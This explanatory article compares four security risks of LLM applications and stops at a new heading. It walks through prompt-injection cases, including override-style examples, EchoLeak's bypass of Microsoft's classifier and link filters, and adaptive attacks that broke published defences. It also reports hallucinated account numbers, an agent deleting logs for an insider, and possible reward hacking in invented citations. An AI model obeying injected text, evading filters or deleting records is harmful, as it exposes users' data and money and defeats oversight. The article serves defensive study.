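# Prompt injection, hallucination, excessive permissions and supply-chain exposure: how the security risks of LLM applications differ

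## How an LLM application works and where it can fail

A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model that takes in text and predicts, one fragment at a time, the text most likely to follow. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the reply, either on its own or to control other software. Examples include chatbots that answer customers' questions and programs that sort a mailbox or place orders. An LLM application is an agent if the model chooses and carries out actions over several steps.

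These applications can do harm because the model is misled or wrong, or because of a decision people made earlier. In the first case, an outsider may plant an instruction that the developer never meant the model to follow (prompt injection), or the model may present a falsehood as true (hallucination). In the second, people may have given the application more access than its task needs (excessive permissions) or relied on models, data or software that others made (supply-chain exposure).

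The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, covers the four risks in separate entries in its current list for LLM applications (OWASP, 2026). According to the trade publication SC Media, the list includes hallucination under "misinformation", a wider category of credible but wrong output, and excessive permissions under "excessive agency", which also covers functions and autonomy that the task does not need.

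### The parts

A company might use a purchasing assistant that reads suppliers' emailed invoices and queries, looks up each invoice in the accounting system and pays it. Such a system typically combines an LLM with external tools and data sources, memory and planning workflows, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

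The model works only with what it learned in training and what the application sends it. Its context is all the text it reads before it answers. For the purchasing assistant, that means the developer's instructions, the clerk's request, the supplier's email, the invoice record and the results of the assistant's earlier actions. Context has a maximum size, called the context window, and long jobs reach it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop's full history would not have fit in the context window, so the model had tools for keeping notes on balances and expected cash flow.

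A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. The model only requests the call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own". To pay an invoice, the purchasing assistant's model writes a structured request with the name of the payment function, an account number, an amount and a reference. Ordinary code carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, functions that a developer defines run in the developer's own application, while some ready-made ones, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers. In both cases, conventional software can check the request and refuse it before it is carried out.

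A permission is a right, enforced by software outside the model, to read certain data or take certain actions. The idea is much older than LLMs. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as contrasted with writing. The same tool can have different permissions depending on the account it uses. The purchasing assistant's payment tool might log in to the bank under an identity that can pay only forty approved suppliers, or it might use the finance director's login. The model would write the same text in either case, but the actions the tool could take would be very different.

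A developer's instruction such as "pay only approved suppliers" is more text in the context, not a permission in this sense. If the model disregards it, nothing else prevents a payment to an unapproved supplier. OWASP's 2026 guidance, as SC Media summarises it, warns developers against using such hidden instructions as the only control over what an application may do. Andon Labs rightly built one limit on the shopkeeping model into the email tool it made for the experiment, which could not send real email whatever the model wrote.

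Finally, most of this system comes from outside the company. The company rents the model from a provider. A software vendor wrote the connector that links the assistant to the accounting system, and that connector relies on packages by programmers the company has never heard of. According to SC Media, OWASP includes third-party models, training data and the adapters that modify a model in an LLM application's supply chain, along with conventional software. The set of components can also change after someone has checked it, because tools and agents may load new packages while they run, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out.

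### Four ways to pay the wrong account

Suppose the company owes £4,200 to a supplier called Harlow Paper, and the money goes to a stranger.

An attacker could send an email that appears to come from Harlow, with an instruction to skip the invoice lookup and send the payment to a new account at once. The model receives this instruction in the same text as the developer's instructions and acts on it. A human clerk might also believe forged bank details, so part of this is ordinary fraud. Unlike forged bank details alone, however, the email can redefine the assistant's task, and the attacker needs only an address to write to, not access to the company's systems.

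The payment can also go wrong without an attacker. If the invoice record comes back with the account field empty, the model may fill it with a plausible string of digits. Something close to this happened in the office shop, where customers paid through Venmo, a payment service. Anthropic reports that for a time the model told them to send their money to an account it had hallucinated. That model is several generations old, and the shop was receiving money rather than sending it, but the same defect would misdirect the £4,200.

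Excessive permissions work differently because they do no harm on their own. The assistant only needs to pay known suppliers sums that match open invoices, but its login allows payments of any size to anyone. A routine request can be enough to trigger a wrong payment. For example, a clerk types "settle up with Harlow", and the model picks Harlow Plastics, a firm that once sent an unsolicited quotation but has never supplied anything. The bank executes the payment because the login permits it.

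In the last version, the model correctly finds Harlow Paper's invoice, copies the account number and writes the request, but a malicious connector changes the number while carrying the request to the bank. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because everything happens under a trusted agent's identity.

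The bank statement would look the same in all of these cases, so an investigator would need a record of the context, the model's requests and the payments that went out. In the injection, the stranger's account number appears in an email, whereas a hallucinated number appears in no document that the model read. With the malicious connector, the payment differs from the model's request. In the Harlow Plastics mix-up, the records are consistent, and the only problem is that the bank accepted the payment.

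### Kinds of harm, and the access behind them

Security specialists classify harms to information by whether they affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), takes its definitions of these terms from NIST, the US standards institute. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who can see information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. Availability means timely and reliable access. The purchasing assistant could breach confidentiality by sending Harlow's prices to a competitor, and availability by flooding the accounting system with requests until it stops responding. The misdirected payment is mainly a failure of integrity, because the ledger now shows a debt as settled when Harlow has received nothing.

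These headings don't identify causes. Each of the four routes could lead to any of the three harms, and the extent of the harm depends on what the assistant can access. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry from the previous edition of the list, describes excessive agency as the weakness that lets a bad output lead to damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The entry lists hallucination and prompt injection as common triggers. Its example is an assistant that summarises a person's email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the developer chose a plugin that can also send them. A malicious incoming email then gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP proposes three remedies, none of which makes the model harder to fool: a plugin that can only read, a login with read-only rights,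 or a rule that the user personally presses "send".

The same reasoning applies to the invented account number. The model's mistake is the same in each case, but the result depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If the assistant can only draft payments, a clerk has to open the draft and may or may not notice the error. If the bank accepts the assistant's payments only to approved accounts, it rejects this one. If the assistant can pay anyone, the money leaves the account.

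An assistant with the finance director's login does no damage while the model gets everything right and nobody attacks, so its excessive permissions can go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in 1975. They observed that flaws that open unwanted paths to information do not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try those paths.

Least privilege, one of their eight design principles, addresses this. Every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". According to the original text, reproduced in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) for a university course on computer security, the main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error.

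The principle reduces the possible loss but doesn't eliminate it, because the access an assistant needs to do its job also allows some mistakes. Even if the purchasing assistant can pay only approved suppliers, and only against open invoices, it can still confuse two approved suppliers or pay a disputed invoice in response to an email urging payment.

A second old idea, the confused deputy, explains why attackers find such an assistant attractive. A confused deputy is a trusted program with high privileges that a less privileged party induces to misuse them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) takes the name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there (a program that translates code) had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics. A user asked it to put debugging output in a file in that directory that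 happened to be the company's billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had no way to mark which requests rested on the user's authority and which on its own.

A supplier is in much the same position as that user. It cannot pay itself from the company's bank account, but it can write to a program that can. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the comparison understates the difficulty. He says engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because they do not reliably separate instructions from data. He recommends a rule of thumb from an exchange between two developers on social media: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A program reading email from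 strangers would then have no privileged tools.

The rule is awkward for the purchasing assistant, which exists to read outsiders' email and then pay them. To follow it strictly, the company would have to split the assistant into one part that reads the email and another that makes payments without seeing the email.

### A proposed division

Separating the cause of a failure from the access behind it suggests two groups for the four risks. Prompt injection and hallucination begin with what the model does, so they can be called model-behaviour risks. Excessive permissions and supply-chain exposure begin with access or trust that people gave, and can be called granted-permission risks.

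This proposal needs testing. If it is a good one, knowing which side a risk falls on should help a company work out who can act and how. The purchasing assistant's owner can quickly cut its payment rights in software separate from the model, then try a forbidden payment to confirm that the bank refuses it. The owner can also remove a connector or decline to install it. No equivalent setting makes the model immune to a hostile email or incapable of making up a number.

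Existing guidance gives some reason to doubt this division into two groups. OWASP lists the risks in separate categories but does not sort them into these groups, and SC Media notes that its 2026 guidance stresses that the risks increasingly overlap. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They put prompt injection under behaviour but discuss hallucination mainly under accountability. Under behaviour, they also describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad rights to write to company machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The agencies attribute the deletion to the agent's permissions, which allowed it even though the insider did not belong to the privileged IT group, but one could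 also attribute it to the model's compliance with the request.

Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when its developers added the licence to write in the home directory. On that account the fault lay in the permission, and his remedy was to give the compiler a direct right to the one statistics file and have it use the user's own rights to write the user's output. When an LLM takes the compiler's place, David C locates the weakness in the model, yet most of what he asks designers to do is constrain the actions of the system around it.

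## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what the model reads

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend it to follow. The forged email from Harlow Paper is an example, because it contained an order to skip the invoice lookup, which the assistant followed. An attacker doesn't need to know how to program, since the instructions can be written in plain English or any other language the model can read.

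The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In May of that year, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI company, reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection", and a Twitter user asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" would work on services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The term caught on in September, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), by the programmer Simon Willison, described an experiment that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then tried longer prompts that warned the model to expect such tricks.

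### Direct injection, indirect injection and their neighbours

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing into the application, and the usual victim is its developer. In February 2023, a Stanford student told Microsoft's Bing Chat to disregard its earlier directions, and the chatbot revealed its internal guidelines and its codename, "Sydney".

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions into something the application later reads for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a CV. The attacker never uses the application themselves. David C gives the example of a candidate who adds hidden text to their CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve them for interview. In a real case in early 2025, researchers found academic papers with hidden text meant to get favourable reviews from AI systems.

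Indirect injection is usually worse for a company because an outsider who plants text in an employee's mailbox gains the employee's access, even though the employee has done nothing wrong. A customer who manipulates a chatbot directly often gains little beyond what their own account already allows.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which someone gets a model to break its maker's rules, for example to obtain instructions for a weapon. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) define a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user, typically to steal that user's data or change files. This definition fits indirect injection well, but direct injection falls in between because the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak. Direct injection overrides the instructions of the application's developer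 rather than the rules of the model's maker. For example, someone who gets a shop's chatbot to write poems has overridden the shop's instructions, but the model's maker has no rule against poems. Some attacks need both techniques, for instance when the planted instruction asks for something the maker forbids.

Misleading data differs from prompt injection. For example, a forged invoice with a new account number contains no instruction, and an assistant that pays it has done what the clerk asked, based on false information.

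In practice, false information and planted instructions are hard to tell apart, and attackers exploit this. Nasr and colleagues present a successful attack in which the planted text describes a company policy under which staff log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. The text is worded as a statement about office procedure, but an agent that has just been asked to move a meeting may treat the deletion as part of its task.

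### One sequence of tokens

Suppose the clerk asks the purchasing assistant to deal with the morning's post. The application joins everything in the context, including the emails, into one text. A program splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a number. The model uses the whole series of numbers to calculate which token is likely to come next. The application adds that token to the end, and the calculation starts again. Nothing in this calculation checks that the sentence that prompted a payment request came from a person entitled to order a payment.

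Applications label text by source. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) describes how the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separate system instructions, user messages and tool results, and how special tokens mark each type once they are joined into a single sequence. Model makers also train their models to give more weight to text labelled as coming from the developer or user. The labels make a model less likely to act on an order in an email, but they are only tokens in the same sequence.

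The application also can't simply block the email's influence on the model, because the assistant has to take the amount and the invoice number from it. The email needs to affect those details without affecting what the assistant is trying to do, which is difficult because both effects happen through the same calculation.

### The comparison with SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose a web page lets visitors look up a supplier by name, and its code pastes whatever the visitor types into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor can then change the command by typing a piece of SQL instead of a name, which may let them read the entire database or alter it.

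Programmers have a dependable remedy, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the value for the blank separately. The structure of the command is then fixed, and the database treats the value as a name to search for even if it looks like SQL. This protection also covers inputs nobody has anticipated.

Willison had this contrast in mind within days of his first post. He knew how to beat SQL injection, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". Three years later David C set out for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) why an equivalent remedy may never arrive. His argument runs as follows:

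1. SQL injection and several other serious classes of vulnerability come from the same mistake, which is that a system handles data as if it were instructions.
2. Engineers can correct this mistake at the root, because a database processes instructions and data in different ways. A parameterised query enforces that difference.
3. An LLM has no such difference to enforce. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.
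4. Detecting attacks, marking data, and training a model to put instructions ahead of data are attempts to lay a distinction over a technology that does not contain one. They can make an attack less likely to succeed, but they cannot rule it out.
5. An LLM with tools is therefore best understood as a confused deputy, and because engineers cannot supply the missing distinction, it is an "inherently confusable" one.

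He concludes that prompt injection leaves a residual risk, which remains after all chosen defences are in place and which no product can remove. Designers should consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and limit that harm with ordinary software. They should also log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. An organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without an LLM.

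SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when much of the web already depended on databases and few sites had protected themselves. David C fears that companies will repeat this pattern with LLMs, building them into most of their software and learning from the breaches afterwards.

The most debatable step in the argument is inferring what training can achieve from how LLMs work. Bank clerks have no built-in boundary between instructions and data either, but they don't usually obey orders written on invoices. Training might produce a model that is just as hard to fool, or harder. David C allows for this, predicting only that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. His claim that LLMs come with no guarantee comparable to a parameterised query is firmer, and it doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed.

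### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an indirect injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, documents and chats.

The attack began with an email to an employee, who did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot would search for relevant material and put the attacker's email into the model's context along with genuine documents. The email contained instructions to pick out sensitive information from that context and write it into the web address of an image. When Copilot's answer appeared, the employee's browser would try to load the image, sending the address, with the stolen information in it, towards the attacker's server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee would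 not have clicked on anything.

Aim Labs found a way around each of Microsoft's defences along this route. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, so the researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but those included Microsoft services that an attacker could make fetch content from elsewhere.

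Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May, before the disclosure, and knew of no customer who had lost data through it. Reddy and Gujral later analysed the case and described it as the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit against an LLM system in production.

The link filter and the list of approved addresses were conventional software, with gaps that engineers can close permanently. The classifier is harder to fix permanently, because Microsoft could train it to catch the wording that Aim Labs used, and an attacker could then look for different wording.

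### Defences in and around the model

One defence is to train the model itself. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source, and He et al. note that it gives tool results no authority by default. Anthropic publishes a similar but less strict ranking for Claude. Researchers can also train a model on examples of attacks. Two such defences, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, use training data with instructions planted in the text the model is meant to process.

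Other defences change the text the model reads. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to attend to, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that text doesn't come last in the context. David C mentions Microsoft research in which marking data sections made injection harder. He is warier of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction.

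Detectors are usually smaller models that classify text as safe or unsafe before the main model reads it or after it has replied. Other detection methods run a model on the suspect text and check its behavior. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text. If the model does not repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, something in the material it read probably caused the call, because the second run did not include the user's request.

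All of these leave the decision to a model. Designs such as CaMeL, by researchers at Google and ETH Zürich, instead restrict what the application can do regardless of what the model writes, so they belong under permissions.

### Tests by attackers who adapt

Developers of these defences often reported that almost no attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions suspected that the tests were too easy. Many tests used a fixed set of known attacks, some written for older models. A real attacker would study the defence and adapt the attack.

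They therefore attacked twelve published defences with adaptive methods. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed malicious texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, and used the best texts to write the next batch. One version trained a language model to write better attacks through reinforcement learning, and another used a genetic algorithm in which a language model supplied the mutations. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. Two of the twelve defences were aimed at jailbreaks, and the automated attacks broke both at least 96% of the time. The results for the other ten were as follows.

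| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text for the model | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Every case tested |
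| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated tasks such as managing email and banking. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark. The human competitors found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting alone. On a set of scenarios that both the humans and the search algorithm tried, the algorithm succeeded in 69% and the humans, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

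Many of the winning texts resembled ordinary office prose, which made them hard for detectors to catch. A detector strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of legitimate mail. Some of the texts presented the malicious action as a formality that had to be completed before the user's request could go ahead, which defeats a defence that only repeats the request. Others imitated the developer's instructions.

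These attackers had advantages that a fraudster might lack. The researchers put no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked detectors, their search algorithm received the detector's confidence score after each try. They warn against using the figures to rank the defences, because the test conditions differed. Still, a benchmark score of 1% rose to 95% when only the attacker's effort changed, so a low score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having as an easy way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

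### Measured rates since then

Models have become much harder to inject since that study. The best published figures over time are for Anthropic's Claude models, and many come from tests by Gray Swan, a security company. In November 2025, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

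The rise in success rate with repeated attempts matters because an attacker can send another email for almost nothing. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ, which is about 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The measured 63% is far lower, evidently because the testers failed in some scenarios whatever they tried and succeeded quickly in others. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any particular application.

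The success rate of attacks also depends heavily on the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported, citing Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities and risks), that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

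Reported attack success rates had fallen again by the summer. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites a rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks from the June system card for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks failed in all 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. In Gray Swan's more general test, the attack success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so greater capability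 alone does not explain the gain in resistance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection. It also reports that, in an automated audit of the model's behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. The audit did not test injection, but injection attacks often use false claims of authority.

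Evidence from outside Anthropic supports this conclusion. In August 2026, He et al. tested six coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, each with a current model. The agents had to set up a simple to-do application from a folder of files that an attacker controlled. The researchers used three published attack methods to pursue thirteen goals, such as stealing a password-like key, deleting a database or opening a back door, and allowed up to ten attempts with each method. One method presented a malicious script as a required security check, another imitated the model's own reasoning, and the third forged the markers that show where a user's message begins.

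When the agents were free to carry out any action, the attacks succeeded in 16 of 234 combinations of agent, method and goal, or about 7%. Of those 16, 14 were against Gemini CLI and none were against Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. The models often identified what the script would do and refused to run it, and they often flagged the forged markers as an attack.

Three of the products also offer automatic review, in which a second model checks each action before it runs. With review switched on, no attack succeeded in any of 117 combinations. This is weak evidence that the review works, because only one attack had succeeded against these three agents without it.

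This is good evidence that attacks which once worked now mostly fail, although the conditions favoured the defence. The attack methods were already public, and the researchers left the malicious code in plain view of the model. Their own new attack, which made the surrounding software pass on the attacker's text under a more trusted label, achieved all thirteen goals on all six agents.

*ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher success rates on a benchmark of 120 malicious tasks, nearly all of which take at least five tool calls. The attack succeeded up to 96.7% of the time against undefended agents and up to 69.2% of the time against agents with a common safety filter. But the attacker is the agent's own user and can also rewrite the descriptions of its tools, which is a supply-chain problem as well. A stranger emailing the purchasing assistant would have neither kind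 of access. The result is more relevant to a company that lets the public use its agent and relies on hidden instructions to limit what people do with it.

### Do better models refute the NCSC's argument?

The case for defences inside the model is stronger now than when David C wrote. He doubted that they could do more than reduce the risk, but the size of the reduction matters. Companies already rely on many protections that work only most of the time, including spam filters and staff judgement. If injection became so difficult that criminals found easier ways to steal, the missing boundary between instructions and data would matter mainly in theory. Opus 5's results suggest that this could happen for web browsing.

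But zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't mean the real success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% level of confidence, and attackers don't choose their methods at random. A zero in one setting also may not hold in another. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a coding environment but failed in most cases when it operated a graphical interface. A parameterised query, by contrast, gives the same protection against SQL injection on any website.

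The attack devised by He and colleagues suggests that training has not supplied the missing boundary between instructions and data. The agents in their study had become good at discounting text with a low-ranking label, and the attack worked by changing the label. Even a model that gives each label the right weight cannot independently verify who wrote the text.

The improvement therefore counts against a pessimistic forecast that defences inside the model would never achieve much. It does not refute David C's central claim, because none of the 2026 results comes with a guarantee against untried attacks. The Decoder notes that OpenAI similarly conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

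The importance of the remaining risk depends on what an attacker could gain. Suppose the 2.0% rate for fifteen attempts applied to the purchasing assistant, and a successful attack diverted the £4,200 owed to Harlow Paper. Fifteen emails would then be worth £84 to the attacker on average, and they would cost almost nothing to send. If the bank paid only accounts on the approved list, the same emails would earn the attacker nothing unless the attacker controlled one of those accounts.

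## Hallucination: when a false answer becomes a security problem

Hallucination is output that is false or refers to something that does not exist, but is presented as true. The purchasing assistant hallucinates when it finds no account number in Harlow Paper's invoice record and makes one up.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Some contradict the user's prompt. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word contains one. Other hallucinations, such as an invented account number, contradict the training data or the outside world.

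An invented account number appears in no record, but false answers can also have other causes, which need different remedies. If the assistant accurately copies a stranger's account number from a forged invoice, the company has to check where its documents come from. If Harlow changed banks in March and the assistant pays the old account, a newer record would fix the problem.

A model that gives a false answer is being deliberately deceptive only if it represents a difference between what is true and what it reports, and acts on that difference. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how often models invent citations but did not claim that the models were deceiving anyone.

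### Why models guess

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. False documents are one source of false answers, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make errors even if every document were true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of sorting statements into true and false. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random, plausible falsehoods. A language model can do the sorting because it gives every statement a probability. Statements above a certain threshold count as true, and the rest count as false. The proof shows that

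error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is the probability that the model's output is false, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false, respectively. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

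For example, each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. δ is also usually small after pretraining, which rewards a model for matching the frequencies of real text. No pattern connects a name with a date, so if a birthday is missing from the training text, the model can sort true dates from false ones barely better than chance. The sorting error is then close to one half, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

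For arbitrary facts like these, the researchers derive a rule of thumb that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule builds on Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because those appear in the training data many times.

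Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up correct answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. However, it would be poor at predicting ordinary text, which is the task pretraining optimises for.

Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, could therefore teach it to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, it scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers select and tune models by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

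### Later research on the causes

The same researchers tested the incentive argument on four leading models of late 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's two scores, accuracy and accuracy minus errors.

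| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but it would have lowered the model's score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. The researchers propose stating the marking scheme in each question. When they did so, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, knowing the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had answered nothing.

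Naboulsi tested the effect of post-training more directly by putting 900 questions to open-weight models saved at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models, but not in the pretrained ones. This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. However, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it was not. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward is to blame is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may simply be better at doing what users ask, including supplying a citation when they have none.

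Citations also show that the rule about facts that appear once is incomplete. Most publications are mentioned in several places, so the rule predicts few errors, yet invented references are common. Kalai and colleagues (2026) suggest that the cause may be how a neural network stores such facts, since it is less reliable than a database of titles.

Theorists disagree about how much hallucination can be reduced. *Innovation* (2026) proves that, under the assumptions of a mathematical framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, a model that produces statements beyond its training data will very probably hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a broader result by Xu and colleagues, that every LLM will hallucinate on some possible inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.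 These positions are compatible if a model cannot answer every question but can learn to decline the ones it would get wrong. The SimpleQA results suggest that the models of late 2025 could only partly do this.

### A person acts on the false answer

A false answer does no damage until someone or something relies on it. In the simplest case, that is a person.

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. The project used to pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, so many fake and AI-generated reports arrived that the small team ended the bounties at the end of January 2026. A report of an invented flaw can look much like a report of a real one, and someone has to study the code to tell them apart.

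The main harm here was to availability, because refuting invented flaws left the team less time for real ones. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, also lists the opposite error, in which AI security analysers dismiss valid reports. That could be worse, because a real flaw might stay unfixed.

Stenberg tried several ways to stop the false reports, according to the Linux news site LWN. He added a form that required reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting they used it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. He came to see people, rather than AI, as the problem.

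Stenberg has good grounds for this. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an interview with a Swedish trade publication in which he counted over a hundred AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. Some senders of false reports may have believed the model, while others may have sent whatever it produced in the hope of a reward. In either case, the model's error reached curl because a person passed it on without checking it.

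### An agent acts on the false answer

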